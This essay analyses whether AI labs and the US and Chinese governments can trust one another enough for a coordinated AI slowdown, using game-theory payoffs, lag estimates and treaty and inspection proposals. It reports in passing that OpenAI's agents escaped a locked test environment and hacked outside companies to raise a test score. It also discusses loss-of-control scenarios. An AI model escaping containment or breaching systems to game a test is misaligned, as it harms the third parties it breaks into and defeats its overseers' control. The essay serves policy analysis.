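# Good faith between AI companies, governments and China as a condition for restraining AI development

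## What good faith means here, and who would need it

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, build artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta; in China, Alibaba and several others compete with them. In 2026 executives and researchers at these labs began to say openly that the work might have to slow down, and that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a joint slowdown, several rival companies and at least two governments would each give up some speed on the understanding that the others were doing the same, but each could gain by quietly carrying on. Good faith is whatever in the parties themselves, rather than inspectors or penalties, would keep them from doing that.

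### Restraint, pacing and pause

Restraint here means any deliberate limit on how fast or how far companies develop advanced AI. The proposals differ considerably in how much restraint they would require.

Pacing means deliberately slowing progress across all leading developers, without necessarily stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in September 2026. The aim is to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two rival AI firms. A pause halts frontier development for a period. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and more than 30,000 people signed its call, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In October 2025 the same institute called for a ban on superintelligence,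 meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

Someone can sincerely want one of these and reject another. More than 1,200 lab employees signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", but a policy analyst quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said many of them "don't want a pause". A lab that backs pacing but opposes a pause isn't making a false promise just because some people would like it to promise more.

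The main reason for having this debate now is the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, each generation speeding up the next. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's new code. People still chose the goals, and Anthropic wrote that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. It also warned that small faults in today's models might compound as the models build their successors. The feared result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.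 By September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that no lab had solved alignment (making a system's goals match what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### What a party wants, and whether it keeps its word

A party has good faith if it both prefers mutual restraint to winning by cheating and intends to keep its word even when cheating would benefit it.

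A party can want AI development restrained and still break its agreements, or keep them without wanting restraint. The head of a lab may sincerely wish the whole industry would slow down, yet break a promise after hearing that a competitor is weeks from a breakthrough. A government might care about little except supremacy but honour a treaty because it wants partners in its other treaties to rely on it. Evidence of one part of good faith is therefore only weak evidence of the other. Speeches and strategy papers are some evidence of what a party wants, but they take little effort to produce. Actions that required a party to give something up are better evidence of both parts, though there are far fewer of them.

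States and companies complicate the second part because they are not single people. Roussel and colleagues describe "nested games" inside each nation, such as an American government's need to win an election within four years, which can conflict with the country's long-term interest. A president may sign an agreement sincerely and then be succeeded by someone who campaigned against it. A chief executive answers to a board and to investors. An honest intention to comply reassures the other side less when the person who holds it may leave their post before the agreement ends.

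Trust is one party's estimate of the probability that another will restrain itself. It differs from good faith because others may disbelieve a sincere party or believe a lying one. Trust can also be low for reasons unrelated to motives. Beijing might accept that an American president wants restraint but doubt that the president can make five competing companies comply.

### Three relationships

The bargain would have to hold between one company and another, between each company and its own government, and between Washington and Beijing.

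For companies, the temptation is mostly commercial, because a lab that slows alone loses customers, staff and investment to labs that do not. Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that others could verify. Verification means the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. Anthropic thinks a pause by one lab could begin at once but would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which lab is ahead.

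A company's relationship with its own government matters because only the government can bind every lab in the country to the same rule, while the labs know far more about what their models can do. Officials need candid reports from companies that may lose money by making them, and the companies need to believe that officials will use those reports for safety and apply the rules evenly. The American record on this was uneven in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* noted reports that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define.

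Washington and Beijing have no higher authority to appeal to. If one government breaks an agreement, the other can complain, retaliate or leave. Both governments also have to answer for companies whose work they may not fully see.

Failure in any one of these relationships can spread to the others. If Washington and Beijing cannot agree, American officials have a reason to refuse binding limits at home, because limits would help China. Without binding limits, each American lab goes back to worrying about its domestic competitors. If the two governments do agree but an American company secretly trains a forbidden model, Beijing would have trouble telling whether Washington had been fooled or had secretly allowed it, and might sensibly respond the same way in either case. A lab that expects officials to punish it for disclosing a dangerous capability will disclose less, and a government that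 does not know what its own labs are doing cannot credibly vouch for them abroad.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of compute growth and restraint, finds that a follower catches up more slowly as it nears a leader that has paused, because there is less left to copy. The leading country can therefore restrain its own labs for somewhat longer than the size of its lead would suggest. The study also finds that this extra time is limited, so domestic restraint still depends on what foreign labs do.

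### A worked example

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, can show exactly when trust would help. Suppose two parties, which could be labs or governments, must each choose whether to restrain themselves or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers show what one party gets, where higher is better, and the other faces the same numbers.

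| One party's choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the payoff from racing while the other side holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 4, so a side does better by cheating a restrained rival than by holding back too. In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, it is 2. Winning alone still has some value, but less than mutual restraint, perhaps because even the winner would run a large risk of disaster.

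Let *p* be the first party's trust, meaning its estimate of the chance that the other party will restrain itself. The expected value of restraint is then 3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, racing is worth 4 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, and restraint is worth 3*p*. Racing is therefore always worth exactly 1 more. A party that is certain its rival will hold back expects 4 from racing and 3 from restraint, and one that is certain its rival will race expects 1 and 0. No level of trust makes restraint rational, so both parties race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

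In the assurance game, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is greater than one half. At a trust of 0.4, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so the party races. At 0.6, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so it holds back.

Trust, then, helps only when interests already overlap, but in that case it can determine whether the parties race. Two parties that both prefer mutual restraint will still race if each thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the other will hold back, and each will then take the other's racing as proof that its distrust was justified.

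In the example, what a party wants sets its payoff from racing alone, and the other part of good faith, keeping one's word, can change that payoff. A government might gain 4 by cheating but value its reputation or honour enough that breaking a promise takes away 2. Its net gain would then be 2, which puts it in the assurance game. Inspection could also change the payoff from outside by making it harder to race alone unnoticed.

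The threshold of one half depends on these particular payoffs. In general, the trust that restraint requires depends on how much a party loses by restraining alone, compared with both racing, and how much it gains by joining a restrained rival rather than cheating it. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. In the assurance game above, both are 1. If the payoff from restraining alone were −3 instead of 0, because the lone restrainer ended up at its rival's mercy, the loss would be 4 and the threshold would rise to 80 per cent. Mutual restraint would then be far harder to reach, even though the parties would want it just as much.

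The threshold can also be low. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. The paper's table seems to swap the other two payoffs, but its argument makes sense only if a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for cooperating alone. On that reading, the threshold is a one-in-nine chance that the other state will cooperate, so even a fairly suspicious state should hold back.

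The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed much of this approach to trust between states. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asked when states can reassure one another by taking steps that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by taking. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with payoffs under which a benign state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and a hostile state would rather exploit it. Neither state knows which kind it is facing. Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other state is benign. The sense used here is broader and also covers a well-meaning party that cannot deliver. The payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use for two benign states also happen to put the threshold at one half. If a benign state faces a hostile one, mutual racing is the only stable result, so good faith on one side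 is not enough.

### Which game the AI race resembles

Axios called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and that is probably still the usual view. Katzke and Futerman think it is mistaken when applied to states deciding whether to build superintelligence. They argue that people who want to race assume superintelligence would overpower any army. If so, losing control of it would also threaten the country that built it, so a rational state should prefer that nobody build it.

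In most formal models, whether mutual caution can hold depends on how large the shared danger is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, let each of two countries develop AI at a baseline speed or an accelerated one. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to arrive first, but it also imposes a risk on both. Suppose that being first is worth 10 more than being second, and that accelerating alone raises the chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. Before counting the risk, the expected gain is 3. If the risk lowers each country's expected payoff by 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers each payoff by 4, mutual caution is stable, provided that each country expects it of the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial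 General Intelligence*, also for RAND, likewise finds that adding shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

A 2026 LessWrong essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a rule of thumb for how likely disaster must be to turn the race into an assurance game. The chance must be at least 10 per cent if disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and at least 50 per cent if disaster would be only as bad as winning would be good.

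Roussel and colleagues add that the danger can be so great that trust stops mattering, which the simple example leaves out. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their formulas give two turning points for evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence can be built. If losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, both states race whatever they believe about each other. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other does not. Trust affects their choices only between these two points. The exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and I don't expect any government to reason with them, but a middle range like this seems a reasonable picture of where good faith could matter.

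All of this concerns the parties' beliefs about the danger, which may differ. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and that governments guide what their companies do. If Washington thinks catastrophe is likely and Beijing thinks it is unlikely, or the reverse, one may be in an assurance game while the other is in a prisoner's dilemma. The same could be true of two labs in the same country. Much of the dispute about good faith is therefore about what each party fears, and researchers hold three broad positions. Some hold that good faith is missing because at least one party would rather win than share restraint, so whoever holds back will be exploited. Others hold that the parties can do without trust, since fear of a shared disaster gives each a selfish reason to hold back and inspection can show whether the others are doing so. A third group holds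 that a large bargain needs more trust than the parties now have, and that they would have to build it through smaller agreements that require each of them to give something up.

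## The case that good faith is missing and restraint would be exploited

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with Beijing, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes the remark but argues that Washington should explore pacing AI development with China anyway.

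Bessent has fairly consistently stressed the importance of America's lead in AI. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). On 20 November, just back from a summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Trump made a similar point to reporters in September, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," as quoted in Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

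This argument applies even to a government that would much rather nobody raced. If Washington would prefer to hold back as long as Beijing did too (an assurance game), but Beijing would prefer to race whatever Washington did (a prisoner's dilemma), both end up racing and Washington's good faith makes no difference. The argument therefore depends on whether Beijing actually has those preferences.

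### Why a pause might reward whoever cheats

The argument usually starts with how easy cheating would be to hide. Anthropic, which wants a coordinated slowdown, conceded this in June: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." The same chips and data centres also do ordinary commercial work. Gordon Goldstein's Council on Foreign Relations article cites Anthropic's admission and several others. Anthropic pointed to the treaty that removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as evidence that rivals can inspect each other, but said that such regimes took decades to build and that AI would not allow that much time. Goldstein adds that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China, although no global pause could work without China's participation. He still thinks the attempt is worth making.

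Breaking a pause could also bring a large advantage. Anthropic wrote that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and recursive self-improvement could make that lead grow. On this view, a secret six-month programme might permanently decide who leads.

Secrecy and a large prize threaten an agreement more together than either does alone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, keeping the agreement is worth 3. If inspectors would catch a cheat with probability *q*, after which both sides would race, cheating is worth 4 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. Breaking the agreement is then better than keeping it only if the chance of detection is below one third. If winning alone is worth 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 9*q*, which is better than keeping the agreement unless the chance of detection is at least seven in nine. The required chance approaches certainty as the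 prize grows, and the inspectors also have to catch the cheat before the new model is finished.

People who expect China to exploit restraint cite its past conduct as evidence. American officials accuse Chinese labs of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Even the Center for American Progress, while urging talks, cites Beijing's long record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property. But these are commercial cases, in which getting caught has usually had minor consequences. They are weaker evidence of whether Beijing would break an agreement meant to prevent a disaster that could also threaten the Communist Party's rule.

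Goldstein judges Chinese motives more harshly. He grants that China has shown some interest in safeguards, "but largely to dull the U.S. edge". He offers no evidence for this, and the claim fits badly with Bessent's, because a country that wants to reduce its rival's lead should welcome a pause that stops the leader. Anyone who holds both views has to expect Beijing to sign an agreement and then continue development in secret. That's possible, but it is a more specific prediction than "the Chinese won't pause", and inspection could test it much more directly.

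The last argument is that a pause would constrain an open society more than a closed one. An American lab that trained a forbidden model would risk leaks by its staff, press exposure, lawsuits and state prosecution. State attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI over the July break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. A Chinese lab working on party orders would have much less to fear from leaks or lawsuits. American policy has added to the imbalance. The Commerce Department's June order kept Anthropic's two newest models off the market for weeks, yet the government exempted Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from its voluntary review framework.

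This asymmetry seems real, but it has some advantages for Washington. If an American breach is likely to leak, Beijing has more reason to believe an American promise. If Beijing can order its labs to hide a training run, it can also order all of them to stop, which no American president has clear legal power to do. American openness also has limits. The administration keeps the review framework secret, and campaigners have sued to see it.

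### How a pause looks from Beijing

The Chinese version of the argument is that a pause would keep China in second place for as long as it lasted. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to a scale that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine the results of many tests. Beijing already complains that American controls on advanced chips are an attempt to hold China back, and it could easily see an American request to stop training as another such attempt.

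Shortly before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post setting out two conditions, which many observers took to be Beijing's own. Under these conditions, Washington should separate genuine security threats from technological competition and should show that any rules bind American companies equally, beginning with outside audits of firms such as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress thinks the second demand sounds worse than it is, because American investigations and audit laws already partly meet it.

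Chinese commentators have also noticed that American labs don't act on their own calls for restraint. In October, 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026) mocked the leading American labs for calling for a slowdown while taking turns releasing the strongest model, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column asking whether a new model had saved face for Chinese AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had released three models between them in September, and Google followed in October. The column shows why those companies' appeals for restraint carry little weight in China, much as Chinese appeals for safeguards carry little weight with Goldstein. It doesn't claim that a pause would be a trap.

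Both suspicions can be reasonable, because they fit different kinds of pause. A freeze on all new training would keep American labs ahead, which is the Chinese worry. A ceiling on capability, set at today's American level, would let Chinese labs keep working until they caught up, which is the American worry. People who say that "a pause" favours the other side have usually assumed one of these designs without saying so.

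### How far ahead the United States is

Bessent's own estimate of the US lead has changed. Curtis's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* reports that in April Bessent said the United States was only three to six months ahead. By late May he was saying that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. Researchers also disagree about the lead, partly because they test different things.

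Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. An April test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar gap of about eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the best public American models in one set of coding comparisons and undermined Washington's confidence that it led by six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

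Tests of hacking ability, which matter more to Bessent's defence argument, gave a less dramatic result. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American governments' testing bodies ran Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also set 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average.

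Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer. In October it scored 55 on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the top American model (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). New American releases in November widened the gap again. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a related index that allows comparison over time, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on 3 December and the American leader 368. An American model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew daily after that because no stronger open model appeared.

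The gap in hacking ability is again wider. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to 10 months for most of 2025. In December, the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this estimate still broadly held, and that Kimi was level with an Anthropic model from June.

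The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to 10 months behind on tests whose questions were secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests alone may understate the lead. All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which a government would want to know when judging what it would give up by pausing.

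China seems much further behind in chips than in models. Bessent said in November that the H200, which belongs to Nvidia's second tier, was the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese efforts to build an equivalent supply of their own were "probably many years behind". He helps run the policy that such a gap would vindicate, so his claim calls for some caution, but spending also suggests a large gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet a lead of years in chips has so far produced a lead of only months in models. The chip advantage may matter more as training runs grow, or it may be less useful than its defenders suppose.

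### Why the size of the lead cuts both ways

If the United States paused AI development for six months and China did not, the result would depend on the size of the American lead. Assuming Chinese labs kept advancing at the pace American labs had set before them, a seven-month lead would leave the United States about a month ahead when it restarted, while a 93-day lead would leave it about three months behind. These estimates probably overstate China's gains, since followers tend to slow down once there is less to copy, but a smaller lead would still make it riskier to pause alone.

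A mutual pause, by contrast, becomes easier for China to accept as the gap narrows. If the United States were far ahead, a freeze would lock China into a clearly inferior position, and Beijing would have good reason to refuse. The follower would lose little standing in a freeze if the two were nearly level. The narrow gap of late 2026 therefore supports Bessent against anyone who wants the United States to stop first and alone, but it also weakens the reason to expect that China would reject a joint stop.

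The official position contains some tension. In May, Bessent said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). If so, the lead is a bargaining asset. Goldstein thinks it may not last, because it rests mainly on access to computing power that China is determined to match. A government that believed both claims would want to bargain with its lead fairly soon.

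### Whether anyone has made the offer

"The Chinese won't pause" is a prediction, since Washington has not asked Beijing to pause, as far as the public record shows. Before the September talks, the American side suggested that labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. In early October, Bessent described a proposed warning system for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue, as Bessent presented it in November, covered model testing and incident warnings "without a commitment to slow AI development".

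Most of the reluctance on record is American. In September, Amodei called for pacing and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" like China. Trump replied within days that the fears were "a hoax". When Trump and Xi agreed on the warning system later that month, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing's suggestion of joint testing and "possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities also stops short of a pause.

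The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent was assuming China would not cooperate, so China's willingness to engage should change the calculation, though the Center admits it might not. Making an offer would carry little risk, since negotiators can talk while training continues. Beijing's answer would be harder to interpret. It might refuse because it prefers to win or because it would gladly restrain itself but thinks the United States is too unlikely to comply, and it might accept while intending either to comply or to cheat. An offer would be more informative if it asked for something a cheat would hate to give, such as early access for inspectors, and if Washington gave the same.

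Bessent had just ruled out a unilateral American pause, but by 17 September he was saying that AI companies could "stop any time", according to Talk Radio 1190's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). A few days earlier, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If every American lab took that advice, the result would be a unilateral pause, so Bessent's two statements are consistent only if the officials expect most labs to carry on.

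### What a lead buys if nobody can control the system

A lead helps protect against people who misuse a rival's model. Whoever has the stronger model first can look for weaknesses in banks, hospitals and power grids and repair them before attackers have a comparable tool. The AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as advance notice of when dangerous abilities will become available without the protections closed developers can apply. Those protections matter because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks in the July tests, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If the world's strongest model were open and similarly safeguarded, defenders would get no notice. This is the best reading of Bessent's November claim, and it seems right about hacking, at least as long as defenders use the months of notice to make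 repairs.

Loss of control is a different danger, and a lead over China does not directly prevent it. The leading country would be the first to reach an uncontrollable system. The agents that escaped in July belonged to OpenAI, one of the laboratories whose lead is supposed to provide the defence. Extra months help only if the leader uses them to slow down and work on control while its rivals are still behind, and a policy of never pausing rules that out. The labs have used a little of their lead this way. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training of new models after their July incidents, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards.

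How convincing the whole argument is therefore depends heavily on how likely one thinks such a failure is. Trump says that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen", and anyone who agrees has good reason to want to keep the lead, since they see a real prize and no shared danger. If the danger is serious, however, winning the race is worth less to either country, and Beijing has a selfish reason to hold back that Bessent's argument leaves out. Someone who takes the danger seriously could still favour racing because they think an American lab would handle a dangerous system better than a Chinese one. The weak safeguards on Kimi K3 give that view some support, but they concern what users can make a model do. After July, it is much harder to say whether American labs are any better at keeping control of the model itself.

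## The case that self-interest and inspection can replace trust

On this view, two governments that each expect the other to cheat could still restrain AI development if both feared the same disaster and each could see what the other was doing. Neither would have to keep its word against its own interest, because inspection would remove the benefit of cheating.

The Center for American Progress applied the idea to diplomacy in September 2026, writing that "mutual trust is not a prerequisite for serious talks about pacing the frontier". Both sides need only understand how bad losing control would be. The Center thinks even the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, because its core interest is staying in power, and an AI system that escaped control and caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The Center suspects Party leaders worry less about Chinese labs, which they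 believe they can manage, than about an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from investors.

The Center presents this as a guess about the Party's thinking, and it is a plausible one. But if Chinese leaders fear American labs and feel sure of their own, they have a reason to want American labs restrained and little reason to restrain their own. Their best outcome would be for the United States to slow down while China carried on, which is the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma. Fear may be enough to start talks, but a bargain would also need some way to detect cheating.

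### How inspection changes the calculation

Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat before it has gained anything, and assume both sides race once a cheat is caught. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cheating a restrained rival is then worth 4 − 3*d* on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. If *d* is above one third, neither side gains by breaking the agreement when it expects the other to keep it, so mutual restraint is stable.

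Each side must still estimate *p*, the probability that the other will comply. With inspection, an honest party whose rival cheats has probability *d* of finding out in time and getting 1 instead of 0. Restraint is therefore worth 3*p* + *d*(1 − *p*), and racing is worth (4 − 3*d*)*p* + (1 − *p*). If *d* is 0.8, these come to 0.8 + 2.2*p* and 1 + 0.6*p*. Restraint is better when 1.6*p* is more than 0.2, so a party should hold back if it sees more than a 12.5 per cent chance that its rival will too, whereas without inspection it would do better to race whatever that chance was.

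If winning alone is worth 20 instead of 4, cheating is worth 20 − 19*d*, which is less than 3 only if *d* is above 17/19, or about 89 per cent. The same method gives the level of trust needed for restraint in other cases, including the assurance game, where winning alone is worth 2.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed if winning alone pays 2 | If it pays 4 | If it pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
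| 0% | 50% | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | No level is enough |
| 80% | 10% | 12.5% | No level is enough |
| 90% | 5% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |

Shared fear and inspection can therefore partly substitute for each other. Mediocre inspectors are enough for two governments that see little value in winning alone, but two that see an enormous prize need nearly perfect ones, and for them the difference between 90 and 95 per cent reliability matters a great deal.

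The calculation assumes that both sides agree on *d* and choose only once, that a cheat suffers no penalty beyond a return to racing, and that the honest side does not fall behind before it detects the cheating. It also assumes that inspection costs nothing and never produces a false alarm, and that each side prefers mutual restraint to an open race, which may not be true of a government that expects to win.

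The chance of detection, *d*, is also easy to overestimate. A state that cheats will use whatever route its rival is least likely to notice, so *d* is the chance of catching a project hidden that way. Inspectors who can see 99 per cent of the world's AI chips might still have a poor chance of finding a programme that runs on the other 1 per cent.

### A treaty that caps training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, have written a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. Other countries could join, and would have good reason to, since members would normally refuse to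 sell AI chips to non-members.

The treaty would limit training by the amount of arithmetic it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. For new runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would have no oversight. The treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, since better methods would otherwise weaken the caps every year.

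To enforce the caps, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Governments would have 120 days to list their clusters. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, then check their use with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs. If inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

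The limit is so low because someone with a larger hidden cluster could break the training ban quickly. Scher and colleagues worked out how long this would take with clusters of different sizes, and which methods could help foreign investigators find them.

| Hidden cluster, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, whistleblowers |
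| 10,000 | 28 hours | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, whistleblowers, watching the black market |

The drafters set the cap below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so reaching it would not by itself be a disaster. A run a hundred times the cap would take 10,000 chips nearly four months, giving investigators a more realistic amount of time.

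The draft is weakest when the United States or China suspects the other. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so either country could veto a search of its own territory and block the most direct way to check for a secret state programme. A veto would look bad, though, and each country could still use its own satellites and electronic surveillance, which the treaty forbids the other to obstruct.

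### Inspectors inside the labs

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, which would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The proposal is a response to sceptics who say a slowdown must wait years for monitoring hardware that a hostile state cannot fool. Inspection would need much less new equipment.

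The inspectors could see almost everything but would not run anything themselves. They would work in the offices and data centres, question staff and examine the machines. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Most AI companies already record much of this, including employees' screens and keystrokes, so they would mainly have to share existing records. Inspectors could use AI systems to search the records and then look into anything suspicious.

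Inspecting the jobs that use the most computing power could reveal things that counting chips cannot, such as whether AI systems are running those jobs to improve their successors. Governments could then limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or forbid them to start training runs. They could also allow further training only for some purposes, such as medicine or safety.

Choussat and Khoja compare hiding a training run from such inspectors to taking off without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison seems fair for a big run inside an inspected company. It doesn't cover projects elsewhere, and for those they fall back on chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data. No one has tried the method on a company whose government wants to deceive the inspectors. In the closest example, the independent evaluator METR has employee-level access at Anthropic, according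 to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, but Anthropic invited it in.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, explains how the bargain would work. First, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then search for existing chips using sales records and the visible size of large data centres, which the forecasters estimate would locate 98.5 per cent of them. Finally, they move those chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country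 can audit the other. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.

Under Plan A, the two governments would set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be and raise it together, then temporarily pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. They would use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

A long slowdown is risky because chips would pile up and the race could restart very quickly if the deal collapsed. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's new computing power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe kill switches held by the rival and data centres in third countries, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Either side could then wreck the other's machines without attacking its home territory. In the two-player example, this reduces the gain from cheating,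 so the inspectors don't have to be as good.

Auditors at the whitesites should be able to see what almost all the world's AI chips are doing, but not the 1.5 per cent that the forecasters assume a cheating government has hidden.

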